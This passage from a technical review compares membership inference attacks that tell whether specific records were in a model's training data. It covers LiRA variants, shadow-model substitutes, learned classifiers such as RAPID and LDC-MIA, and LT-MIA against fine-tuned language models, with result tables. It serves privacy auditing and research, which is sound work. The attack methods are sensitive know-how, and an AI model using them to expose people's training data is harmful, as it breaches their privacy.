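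BaVarIA's gain is larger offline and persists as shadow models are added. With 64 shadow models, it raised the average TPR from 21.6% to 24.6%, and the TPR on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 by 8.3 points. BaVarIA estimates the IN distribution, which offline LiRA ignores, from typical records that the attacker can measure on the shadow models' own training data. It did worse than offline LiRA only on the two CIFAR-10 models, where typical records may poorly predict the behavior of the few that stand out.

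### When the shadow models differ from the target

In all these comparisons, the attacker trained the shadow models in the same way as the target and on the same kind of data. "Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles", the paper that introduced LiRA, tests the attack when these conditions don't hold.

The first experiments varied the training data, using CINIC-10 and 128 OUT shadow models trained on 50,000 images each. LiRA did just as well when the shadow models' training images did not overlap with the target's. It caught fewer members at low FPRs when the target trained on the CIFAR-10 images in CINIC-10 and the shadow models trained on the ImageNet images. Strangely, the AUC rose in that case, and the paper does not explain why.

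They then varied the training method, with 64 shadow models and a global variance. Guessing the wrong optimizer (the algorithm that updates the model's parameters) barely mattered, and neither did using a slightly narrower or wider network of the same family. Guessing the wrong random alterations to the training images mattered most. In a test on CIFAR-10 models that someone else had trained and published, LiRA caught 5% of a ResNet-34's members at 0.1% FPR when the shadow models were also ResNet-34s, and 4% when they were ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s.

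Attacks suffer far more when the shadow models' training data lacks a whole class. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model was trained on child sexual abuse material but cannot legally hold any. To imitate this, the study removed one class at a time from the training data for 16 shadow models and tested the attacks on records from that class. Shadow models that have never seen a class give it almost no probability, so any confidence the target model has in that class looks like evidence of membership. On CIFAR-100, with the images grouped into 20 broad classes, offline LiRA caught 1.4% of members at 1% FPR, barely above the 1% that guessing would catch. RMIA often did worse than LiRA.

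Bertran and colleagues' quantile regression attack caught 3.8%. It learns its thresholds from the target's scores on the classes the auditor does have, and some of what it learns carries over to the missing class. Its advantage was small on CINIC-10. These results do not show that an attack classifier would work equally well with a missing class.

The effect would depend heavily on the classifier's design. Shokri and colleagues train one attack network per class, so they would have no network for the missing class. Salem and colleagues' single network takes the three highest probabilities without the class names, so it could still run. Its performance should drop less than LiRA's, though from a lower starting level.

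It is hard to say which family milder mismatches hurt more, because researchers have measured the two on different scales. Shokri and colleagues' classifier lost some precision with noisy shadow data, and Salem and colleagues' network could transfer between some unrelated datasets, but neither result shows how a classifier's TPR at 0.1% FPR would change. With shadow models of the wrong architecture, LiRA still caught 4% of members, while the attack classifier caught 0.3% with matching shadow models in the LiRA paper's main CIFAR-10 comparison. The targets differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a per-record test can still outperform a classifier under a moderate mismatch, as long as the shadow models can do the target's task.

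### LiRA against well-trained models

Most published LiRA results come from targets that fit their training data almost perfectly. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* gives the attacker 256 shadow models but uses a more realistic target and scoring. It compares LiRA's original training method with two others. One limits overfitting through more varied image alterations, heavier penalties on large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The other starts from a network already trained on ImageNet and adds similar measures.

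The loss ratio in the table is the average loss on new records divided by the average loss on training records. The thresholds here still come from the target's own scores, as in most earlier work.

| Data | Training | Accuracy on new records | Loss ratio | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| | Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| | Pre-trained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
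| CIFAR-100 | Original | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| | Less overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| | Pre-trained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | Original | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| | Pre-trained | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Shopping records | Original | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| | Less overfitting | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

The developer lost at most two points of accuracy and often gained some. Accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. For example, the original CIFAR-10 model was only six points more accurate on training images than on new ones, but its loss was 71 times lower on the training images. Across 41 training configurations, LiRA's success generally rose with the loss ratio, but the original shopping model leaked more than the pre-trained CIFAR-100 model despite a slightly lower ratio.

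Per-record variances also became less useful on some of these models, even with 256 shadow models. Using the global variance instead raised LiRA's TPR from 2.7% to 3.5% on the less overfitted CIFAR-10 model and from 0.5% to 0.8% on the pre-trained one, but did not help on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result matches Brännvall's finding that simpler attacks do better when the signal is weak.

#### Thresholds from shadow models and rare members

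The study then took its thresholds from the shadow models, as an outside attacker would have to. It also calculated precision for populations where only 10% or 1% of candidates are members. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for an intended FPR of 0.001%, averaged over the 256 models, with each serving as the target once.

| Training | TPR | Actual FPR | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
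|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Less overfitting | 0.22% | 0.033% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Pre-trained | 0.08% | 0.017% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

Two of the averages for the model with less overfitting seem to conflict. If every target had a TPR of 0.22% and an FPR of 0.033%, precision with 10% members would be only 43%, not 90.9%. The threshold probably worked well on most targets but failed badly on a few, which raised the average FPR. An attacker with a single target can't tell whether the threshold works on it.

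A looser threshold identifies more members, but its results are less reliable. At an intended FPR of 0.1%, precision on the pre-trained CIFAR-10 model was 37% when 10% of candidates were members and 5% when 1% were. Precision on the original model was much higher, at 92% and 51%.

#### Repeating the attack

The study also ran the whole attack 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seeds. It counted an image as flagged in a run if LiRA detected it in at least one of the 128 models that had trained on it. At 0.001% FPR, 4,833 images were flagged in at least one run and 367 in all 12, an overlap of 7.6%. At 0.1% FPR, the overlap was 15.2%.

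This measure makes LiRA look less stable than it is, because the overlap can only shrink as runs are added. About half of the images flagged by either of two runs were flagged by both. A typical run flagged about 1,550 images at 0.001% FPR, so the 367 common to all runs were nearly a quarter of its total. Still, an auditor who repeated the audit would get a noticeably different list of exposed records.

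Ranking the images gave more consistent results across runs than applying a threshold. The study scored each image by the gap between its typical likelihood ratio when it was a member and when it was not. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.83. When the study took the top 2.24% of images from each run, 368 images appeared in all 12 runs, almost the same number as with the threshold. But only 2,280 images appeared in at least one run, compared with 4,833 with the threshold.

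#### What this implies for weaker attacks

The study tested only LiRA and a single threshold for all records, and predicts that weaker attacks will do no better than LiRA. The single threshold stayed between about 0.1% and 0.16% TPR at 0.1% FPR under every training method, which is so close to guessing that it could hardly get worse. An attack classifier probably gets weaker too, since it relies on the same difference between members' and non-members' outputs. The gap between it and LiRA must also shrink, because when LiRA catches only 0.5% of members at 0.1% FPR, where guessing catches 0.1%, no other attack can do much worse.

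It is less clear that the attacks would rank the same on models that generalise well as on overfitted ones. The loss-trajectory classifier beat RMIA on some of Bai and colleagues' fine-tuned models, and within LiRA the simpler variance estimate overtook the more complex one on the models that generalised best.

### Cheaper substitutes for shadow models

In the re-evaluation, training 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 took about 29 hours, compared with seven minutes for one target model. Recent attacks are designed to calibrate for each record with less computation.

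One way is to make each shadow model more informative. Ordinary shadow models don't use the target at all, so their scores on a record vary widely from model to model. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, train models that imitate the particular target under attack. In the offline version, the attack, IMIA, works as follows:

1. Train a model on the attacker's own records to match the target's output probabilities on them. The loss is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the two models' log probabilities. With 100 classes, the true class and the likeliest wrong class each count 11 times as much as any other. The result stands in for an OUT model.
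2. Continue training that model in the ordinary way on selected "pivot" records, which turns it into an IN model for those records.
3. Repeat to get a small set of such pairs.
4. For the tested record, collect OUT scores from the OUT models. For IN scores, use those of the pivot records most similar to it.
5. Compare the target's score with the average of each set.

In its designers' comparison on six datasets, IMIA beat every other attack while using less than 5% of the computation of the leading ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, its TPR at 0.001% FPR was more than nine times that of the best earlier offline attack. Brännvall points out that IMIA's main score is the same as BASE2's, with two means and a constant variance. The improvement must therefore come from the imitative training rather than a better test, and an attacker could combine IMIA's models with any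 of the other scores.

Another attack, from *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, trains no extra models. It replaces OUT scores with the target's own scores on similar images, called neighbours. If the neighbours are too similar to a memorised image, the target is unusually confident about them as well, which hides the evidence that it trained on that image. If they are too different, they no longer show how the target would treat the tested image without having trained on it. The neighbours are either the most similar images of the same class from held-out data or variations generated with Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

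Its strongest version scores generated neighbours on a copy of the target saved early in training, before the model has memorised much. An outside attacker rarely has such a copy, so this version suits developers who audit their own models. The table compares its TPR at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10 with that of an existing attack that also trains no extra models but does not calibrate for each record. RelaxLoss is a defence that reduces leakage without a formal guarantee.

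| Target's training | No per-record calibration | Neighbours | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| DP-SGD | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

The mislabelled test images raise all these rates. Using the neighbours in place of shadow models recovers 88% of LiRA's true positive rate on the undefended model, but only 31% with RelaxLoss and 21% with DP-SGD. The substitution works best where members are easiest to detect.

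## Classifiers given calibrated inputs

Early attack classifiers gave the same answer for the clear and the blurred horse photograph because they received only the target's output, which was the same for both. An attacker can fix this by adding each record's shadow-model scores to the classifier's input. The classifier can then learn that a loss of 0.11 is ordinary for a record on which other models also have low loss, but suggests membership for one on which their loss is high. It is still a single network trained on thousands of records, so it has far more examples to learn from than each of ELSA's separate regressions.

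To train such a network, the attacker needs one shadow model as a stand-in for the target. The attacker knows which records the stand-in was trained on, so they can label its outputs as member or non-member. Other shadow models that were not trained on the tested records supply OUT scores. The attacker trains the network on the stand-in's members and non-members, then computes the same inputs for the target and applies the network to them.

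### What the raw loss adds to a calibrated score

Mean subtraction, the calibration that Watson and colleagues introduced, keeps only the gap between a record's average OUT loss and its loss on the target. He, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* that attackers should also keep the target loss. In their experiment, among images on which a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 had a loss above 1, calibration sharply raised the scores of about half of the non-members, some to above 7.

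Suppose a non-member has a loss of 10 on the OUT models and 3 on the target. Its calibrated score is the difference, 7, which is higher than most members reach. Yet the target gives the true label a confidence of only 5%, and a model trained on the record would rarely be so wrong. The loss of 3 is enough to rule the record out, but it can't be recovered from the calibrated score.

Chance differences between models produce many such cases. If a non-member's score has variance σ² on every model, and the models are independent, the difference between the target's score and the average of K OUT scores has variance

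σ² + σ²/K

Training more OUT models shrinks the second term but does not change the first, so hard records with widely varying losses can still get high calibrated scores by chance.

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2024), in *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks*, point out a similar problem with easy members. A member that every model classifies confidently and a hard non-member that every model gets wrong both have calibrated scores near zero. Their losses on the target model are very different, so an attacker with both the loss and the calibrated score can tell them apart.

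RAPID, the attack of He and colleagues, trains a small four-layer network with cross-entropy loss on two inputs, the negative of the target loss and the calibrated score. LDC-MIA, the attack of Shi and colleagues, uses three inputs: the log of the target's confidence, a calibrated score and the record's true class. It first divides the calibrated score by the number of similar records in the attacker's own data. Two records count as similar if a shadow model's final-layer outputs for them point in broadly the same direction. Shi and colleagues add this step because training on similar records may be enough for the target to do well on a non-member.

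The network also partly makes up for an offline attacker's lack of IN models, which would show how training on a particular record changes its loss. The stand-in has thousands of members, and from them the network can learn what loss a member usually has, given its average loss under other models. RMIA fills the same gap with a formula and a constant that the attacker chooses.

### Calibrating with distilled copies

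The loss-trajectory classifier is calibrated using models that imitate the target. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, started with images on which the target's loss was below 0.02. The non-members in this group were mostly easy images whose losses had been low throughout training, while members' losses had fallen more slowly. On average, the model settled on its final prediction after 26.1 passes through the data for non-members and 35.4 for members.

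The attacker can't watch the target train, so they track a record's losses on a distilled copy instead. The network receives these losses and the record's loss on the target itself. The attacker also distils the stand-in, even though its real training history is available, because the losses of two distilled copies are easier to compare.

The copies learn only from the output probabilities of the model they imitate, on records that the attacker doesn't test. Each copy is therefore roughly an OUT model for the tested record, although the target's probabilities may pass on some traces of its training data.

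Xu and Tan (2025), in *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models*, distil many shadow models on random subsets of the attacker's data and use only the fully trained ones. For each record, their network receives the target loss and the mean and standard deviation of the shadow models' losses. An online version, DSMIM online, also receives the mean and standard deviation for shadow models trained on the record. These inputs are close to the statistics that LiRA estimates, but the attack replaces LiRA's test with a trained network and trains the shadow models differently.

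| Attack | What the network receives | Extra models |
|---|---|---|
| Loss trajectory | Target loss and a series of losses on a distilled copy | 1 stand-in, 2 distilled copies |
| LDC-MIA | Target log confidence, calibrated score weighted by similar records, true class | 1 stand-in, 1 OUT model |
| RAPID | Target loss and calibrated score | 1 stand-in, 4 OUT models |
| DSMIM, offline | Target loss, mean and spread of OUT losses | 1 stand-in and up to 32 distilled models |

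### Results with a few extra models

All three of the lower-compute attacks clearly beat mean subtraction at low false positive rates (FPRs). The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) at 0.1% FPR, with mean subtraction's result from the same experiment in brackets. Each row has its own target models, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
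| Loss trajectory | 2.1% (0.5%) | 4.9% (0.9%) | 5.3% (0.6%) |
| LDC-MIA | 1.6% (0.4%) | 4.2% (0.9%) | 1.6% (0.4%) |
| RAPID | 5.1% (1.4%) | 18.8% (2.0%) | 4.9% (1.3%) |

The networks identify between 3.6 and 9.4 times as many members as mean subtraction does. The advantage comes from the inputs as well as the training. Salem and colleagues' network, which receives only the target's output, never exceeded 0.2% on these targets in tests by both Liu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues. When Shi and colleagues removed one input of LDC-MIA at a time, removing the calibrated score reduced performance the most. Removing the class reduced it mainly at low FPRs, while removing the raw score reduced it at all FPRs.

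The loss-trajectory result on CINIC-10 depends heavily on how much data the attacker has. Liu and colleagues distilled with 220,000 images, 22 times as many as the target had trained on. With 20,000 images, the TPR fell from 5.3% to 1.8%, although the distilled copy classified new images almost equally well. In tests by Wang and colleagues on the same dataset and architecture, the attack caught only 0.8% of members. Their attacker had 30,000 images in total, which probably explains much of the difference.

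Liu and colleagues also ran online LiRA on the CINIC-10 target, with 256 shadow models. It identified 5.0% of members, slightly fewer than their own attack's 5.3%. They limited LiRA to one query per image to match their attack, so it lost the gain it usually gets from querying altered copies.

Shi and colleagues varied the number of shadow models, using a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 as the target:

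| Shadow models | TPR at 1% FPR, online LiRA | TPR at 1% FPR, LDC-MIA | AUC, online LiRA | AUC, LDC-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4% | 9.1% | 0.599 | 0.794 |
| 8 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 0.656 | 0.802 |
| 16 | 7.1% | 9.1% | 0.688 | 0.807 |
| 32 | 15.8% | 8.8% | 0.757 | 0.805 |
| 256 | 21.3% | 9.0% | 0.792 | 0.806 |

LDC-MIA beats LiRA with up to 16 models but does worse with 32 or more. At 32 models, LiRA catches almost twice as many members. Extra models barely change LDC-MIA's results because they only refine the average OUT score used to compute one of its inputs. The network never learns how much a record's scores vary, which LiRA estimates better with every additional model. LDC-MIA keeps a higher area under the ROC curve (AUC) throughout, so a researcher who reported only the AUC would conclude that the classifier wins regardless of the number of models.

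LiRA's poor results with few models may be partly due to how Shi and colleagues estimated its variances. In Brännvall's tests with eight models, using one global variance more than tripled LiRA's TPR on a similar target. Even so, LDC-MIA needs far less computation. Its two extra models took 39 minutes to train, compared with about 81 hours for 256 models.

### Offline LiRA as a baseline

RAPID's best-known result is a 5.1% TPR at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues describe this as approximately 2.5 times offline LiRA's TPR, but their table gives 2.2% for offline LiRA, so the ratio is closer to 2.3. RAPID's relative lead is similar on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (2.9% against 1.0%), and smaller on CIFAR-100 (18.8% against 11.5%) and CINIC-10 (4.9% against 3.6%).

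LiRA's own paper reports 7.1% for the offline attack on CIFAR-10, more than three times the figure in this comparison, but the experimental setups differed. LiRA's designers attacked a Wide ResNet trained on 25,000 images, which was about 92% accurate on new images. He and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 trained on 10,000 images, which was 82.4% accurate. LiRA's designers also drew the shadow models' training sets from the same pool as the target's, so a typical shadow model shared about half of its training images with the target. He and colleagues gave the attacker a separate set of images.

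They never test which difference matters, but the attacker's data is the most likely explanation. When they switched to LiRA's method of choosing training sets, online LiRA identified 11.9% of members on a VGG-16 target, so VGG-16 isn't hard to attack. In the original paper, the offline attack's TPR was at most 20% below the online attack's with the same number of shadow models. If that held here, offline LiRA would identify more than 9% of members.

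Separate data can't be the whole problem, because LiRA's designers found that their attack worked just as well on CINIC-10 when the shadow models shared no images with the target. But their shadow models trained on 50,000 images each, while He and colleagues' attacker had only 20,000 images set aside for OUT models. If 128 models train on nearly the same small set, a record's scores vary too little among them, so LiRA underestimates the OUT variance and ordinary non-members look like members. LiRA's AUC of 0.534 in this experiment, well below the 0.643 of a single loss threshold, fits this explanation.

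Offline LiRA also did badly in the other papers. Liu and colleagues measured 2.1% with 128 OUT models on CINIC-10, compared with 5.0% for the online attack. Xu and Tan measured 0.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.9% online. On CIFAR-100, their offline LiRA caught 0.4% of members at a 1% FPR, which is worse than random guessing. Beating offline LiRA in conditions like these is weak evidence that a classifier is better than a working likelihood test.

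The comparison with online LiRA is more informative. He and colleagues gave RAPID 64 OUT models and chose the training sets in the same way as LiRA's designers:

| Data | TPR at 0.1% FPR, RAPID | TPR at 0.1% FPR, online LiRA | AUC, RAPID | AUC, online LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.9% | 11.9% | 0.808 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.3% | 43.6% | 0.974 | 0.972 |
| CINIC-10 | 13.9% | 12.4% | 0.826 | 0.778 |
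| SVHN | 5.8% | 6.5% | 0.641 | 0.629 |

LiRA catches slightly more members on three of the four datasets, but RAPID has the higher AUC on all of them. RAPID does this without IN scores, which saves an offline attacker real work. However, its rise from 5.1% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 depends on using more OUT models and on sharing training images with the target. He et al. found diminishing gains beyond two OUT models, so the shared images probably account for much of the rise. They object that an outsider couldn't arrange such an overlap for LiRA, but the same objection applies to RAPID's 10.9%.

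He and colleagues also combined the two attacks by giving a network each record's raw loss and offline LiRA score. On CIFAR-10, the TPR rose from 2.2% to 4.5% and the AUC from 0.534 to 0.775. The likelihood test had ranked many high-loss non-members as likely members, and the network learned to discount them. A classifier can therefore correct a test whose assumptions fail, provided they fail in the same way on the stand-in as on the target.

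### The same numbers in a network and in a test

Xu and Tan come closest to a direct comparison between a trained classifier and LiRA's test. They let every attack except the loss-trajectory classifier use up to 32 shadow models, and attacked targets trained on 10,000 images. At 0.1% FPR, their online network identified 9.1% of members on CIFAR-10, 20.4% on CIFAR-100 and 10.8% on CINIC-10, compared with 7.9%, 18.7% and 7.8% for online LiRA.

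The attacks also differed in how the attacker trained the shadow models, so Xu and Tan tested every combination on CIFAR-10. The table gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR and the variation between runs:

| How the shadow models were trained | LiRA's test | Network |
|---|---|---|
| On true labels | 7.9% ± 1.1 | 8.0% ± 0.9 |
| By distilling the target | 7.7% ± 1.0 | 9.1% ± 0.9 |

With ordinary shadow models, the network and the test perform almost identically, although the network had fewer models to work with because half of them were used for the stand-in's side. In theory, the difference should be small, since a well-trained classifier estimates the same likelihood ratio as the test.

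Distillation helps the network but lowers the test's AUC from 0.801 to 0.649. LiRA assumes that the shadow models behave like the target, but distilled models differ systematically from the target because they learn from probabilities instead of labels. The network can learn to allow for those differences because the attacker distils the stand-in in the same way.

According to PeerJ's *Review History* (2025), a referee couldn't see why a neural network would beat a statistical measure on three numbers with clear statistical meanings, and later asked for results from simpler models. The published paper includes them. In the offline attack, logistic regression caught 7.2% of members on CIFAR-10, 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and 9.1% on CINIC-10, while the four-layer network caught 7.5%, 11.1% and 8.4%. At 1% FPR, the network was ahead on all three datasets, but by less than two percentage points.

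A logistic regression on these inputs ranks records by a weighted sum of the target loss, the mean OUT loss and the spread. Mean subtraction is the special case with weights of −1, +1 and 0. Much of the benefit of a trained classifier may therefore come from choosing better weights, which requires only a simple model.

Xu and Tan give a different reason for preferring the network. They argue that LiRA misses members with low "self-influence", which they define as the gap between the target's logit-scaled confidence and the average among OUT models. When offline LiRA uses one variance for all records, its score rises with this gap by construction, so the correlation they report between the two is nearly true by definition. They also show that 98.5% of members get a score above 0.6 from the network, compared with about 69% from LiRA. But the network raises some non-members' scores too, and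 the attacker can put the threshold anywhere, so the attacks should be compared by TPR at a fixed FPR. At 0.1% FPR, the network's TPR is only 0.1 points higher when both attacks use shadow models trained on true labels, and 1.4 points higher when both use distilled ones.

### Predicting a threshold from the record itself

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, replace shadow models with a network that estimates a record's difficulty from its contents. They collect records outside the target's training set and query the target on each one. A record's score is the target's raw score for the true class minus its highest raw score for any other class. They train a regression model to predict, from the image alone, the score that only a share α of similar non-members would exceed. The attacker guesses "member" if the target's score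 on a record reaches the predicted level.

The regression model learns by minimising the "pinball" loss. If it predicts a threshold t for a record with score s, the loss is

max( α(t − s), (1 − α)(s − t) )

With α = 1%, the loss is 0.01 when the threshold is one unit above the score and 0.99 when it is one unit below. Raising the threshold slightly therefore increases the loss on each record below it and reduces the loss on each record above it by 99 times as much. The two effects balance when exactly 1% of the scores lie above the threshold.

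Bertran and colleagues prove that the attack's average FPR is exactly α if the model minimises the expected loss and could shift all its predictions by a constant. If the model could also shift its predictions separately for certain groups of records, the FPR is α within each group as well. A single threshold for all records guarantees only the average rate.

The attacker trains one model, whose architecture need not resemble the target's. Bertran and colleagues used the same pre-trained image network against every image target. The table gives each attack's precision at 0.1% FPR against ResNet-50 targets, on test sets with equal numbers of members and non-members:

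| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all records | 60.9% | 65.8% | 46.8% |
| LiRA, 2 shadow models | 83.2% | 98.7% | 56.0% |
| LiRA, 8 shadow models | 93.7% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Quantile regression | 64.5% | 85.4% | 99.6% |

These precisions understate the difference between the attacks. On ImageNet, quantile regression's 99.6% precision corresponds to a TPR of about 28%, and LiRA's 98.7% to about 8%. On CIFAR-10, LiRA has the higher TPR, at about 1.5% with eight models, compared with about 0.2% for quantile regression.

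The amount of data probably explains the reversal. The regression model trained on 25,000 images for the CIFAR datasets and more than 20 times as many for ImageNet. Learning to judge an image's difficulty from its pixels takes many examples, while shadow models measure it directly. On the CIFAR datasets, Bertran and colleagues had to simplify the task by predicting a mean and a standard deviation for each image instead of the threshold itself. They also lacked the computing power to run LiRA on ImageNet with 64 shadow models, the number its designers used.

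On every dataset, the attack whose thresholds had the lowest pinball loss on non-members also performed best, whether it was LiRA or the regression. This supports the view that accurate per-record thresholds matter more than the method that produces them. The regression network is trained without labelled members, so it cannot learn how training changes a record's score.

### Learned attacks on language models

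RAPID's advantage is smaller on text. He and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. On the smaller version of BERT, RAPID caught 1.1% of members at 0.1% FPR, and mean subtraction caught 0.4%. On the larger version, both caught 0.2%. He and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained language model gives most non-members a small loss, so the raw loss can rule out fewer of them.

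LT-MIA, the attack in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, gives a classifier much more to work with. It targets models that a developer has fine-tuned from a public language model. The attacker runs each text through the fine-tuned target and through the original public model, which serves as an OUT model because it hasn't been through the fine-tuning. The attacker then computes 154 features for each of the text's 128 tokens (words or parts of words):

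- **Target model (45 features):** the loss on the token, the raw score and rank of the correct token, the raw scores of the 20 likeliest and 20 least likely tokens, and the mean and standard deviation of the loss over the whole text.
- **Public model (45 features):** the same measurements, using the target's choice of likely and unlikely tokens.
- **Comparison (64 features):** the difference between the two losses, summaries of that difference over the whole text, and the rank that one model gives to tokens near the top or bottom of the other's list.

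A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads the 128 sets of features in order and returns a probability of membership. It has fewer than 500,000 parameters and is trained with a cross-entropy loss.

The attacker fine-tunes ten public language models on each of three text collections and labels the texts by whether the model trained on them. This gives 30 combinations with 18,000 texts each. The paper describes the method as working without shadow models, although the 30 fine-tuned models serve the same purpose. The novelty is that none of them has to resemble the target, so one trained classifier can attack many different models.

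Varied training data helps a classifier generalize. One trained on 18,000 texts from a single combination of model and dataset had an AUC of 0.998 on new texts from that combination but 0.796 on other models and datasets. Spreading the 18,000 texts over 30 combinations raised the AUC on other models and datasets to 0.860.

The strongest competitor is EZ-MIA, a hand-made statistic that adds up how much fine-tuning changed the probabilities at the positions where the target's prediction is wrong. The table gives the average TPR at 0.1% FPR over four datasets. The last three rows are for models that aren't standard transformers, a kind the classifier was not trained on.

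| Target | LT-MIA | EZ-MIA | Mean subtraction | One loss threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven new transformers | 17.1% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Mamba | 24.0% | 24.0% | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| RWKV | 29.2% | 27.7% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| RecurrentGemma | 16.6% | 22.6% | 4.6% | 7.4% |

LT-MIA catches almost three times as many members as EZ-MIA on transformers and about the same number on Mamba. It catches fewer on RecurrentGemma, even though its AUC there is higher (0.936 against 0.915). The dataset matters at least as much as the type of model. On WikiText-103, EZ-MIA catches almost no members of any model at this FPR, while LT-MIA averages 17% on the transformers. On news summaries from the XSum dataset, EZ-MIA catches more members than LT-MIA on all three non-transformer models. On AG News, a collection of news articles, each attack catches about 5% on the transformers.

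These rates are also noisy. The stated split leaves about 500 non-members to test on for each model and dataset, so an FPR of 0.1% allows no false alarms. A single unusual text can therefore change the result considerably, although averaging over 28 combinations makes the transformer figures steadier than the others.

To find out which inputs matter, the researchers shuffled each group of features among the texts, one group at a time, and measured how far the AUC fell. On transformers, shuffling the comparison features lowered it by 0.390, the target's own features by 0.259 and the public model's by 0.185. The order was the same for the other three types of model. So LT-MIA depends most on the contrast between a model that may have trained on the text and one that didn't, as LDC-MIA does with images.

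The design of the classifier matters more here than in Xu and Tan's attack, where a large network has little to discover from three inputs. On new models and datasets, the transformer had an AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.875 for a simpler network that averaged the features over all tokens and 0.839 for logistic regression. Nobody has a formula for the likelihood ratio of 154 features at each of 128 positions, and a trained model can find patterns in them that a hand-made statistic misses.

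The paper claims more broadly that learned attacks outperform hand-made ones, citing Shokri and colleagues and Salem and colleagues. The evidence from image models doesn't support this. At low FPRs, Shokri's classifier did far worse than LiRA, and Salem's did about as well as a single loss threshold. Classifiers with calibrated inputs do much better, but RAPID only roughly matches online LiRA, and LDC-MIA does worse than online LiRA once there are 32 shadow models.

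LT-MIA's results don't settle the question for language models either, because its competitors use at most one OUT model. The paper cites LiRA's authors for its mean-subtraction baseline, but it doesn't run LiRA with many shadow models, on the grounds that training them takes too much compute for large language models. That is true of pre-training, but fine-tuning takes much less. The whole study, including 70 fine-tuning runs, took about 30 GPU-hours, so running LiRA with 64 shadow models against at least one of the smaller targets seems to have been feasible.
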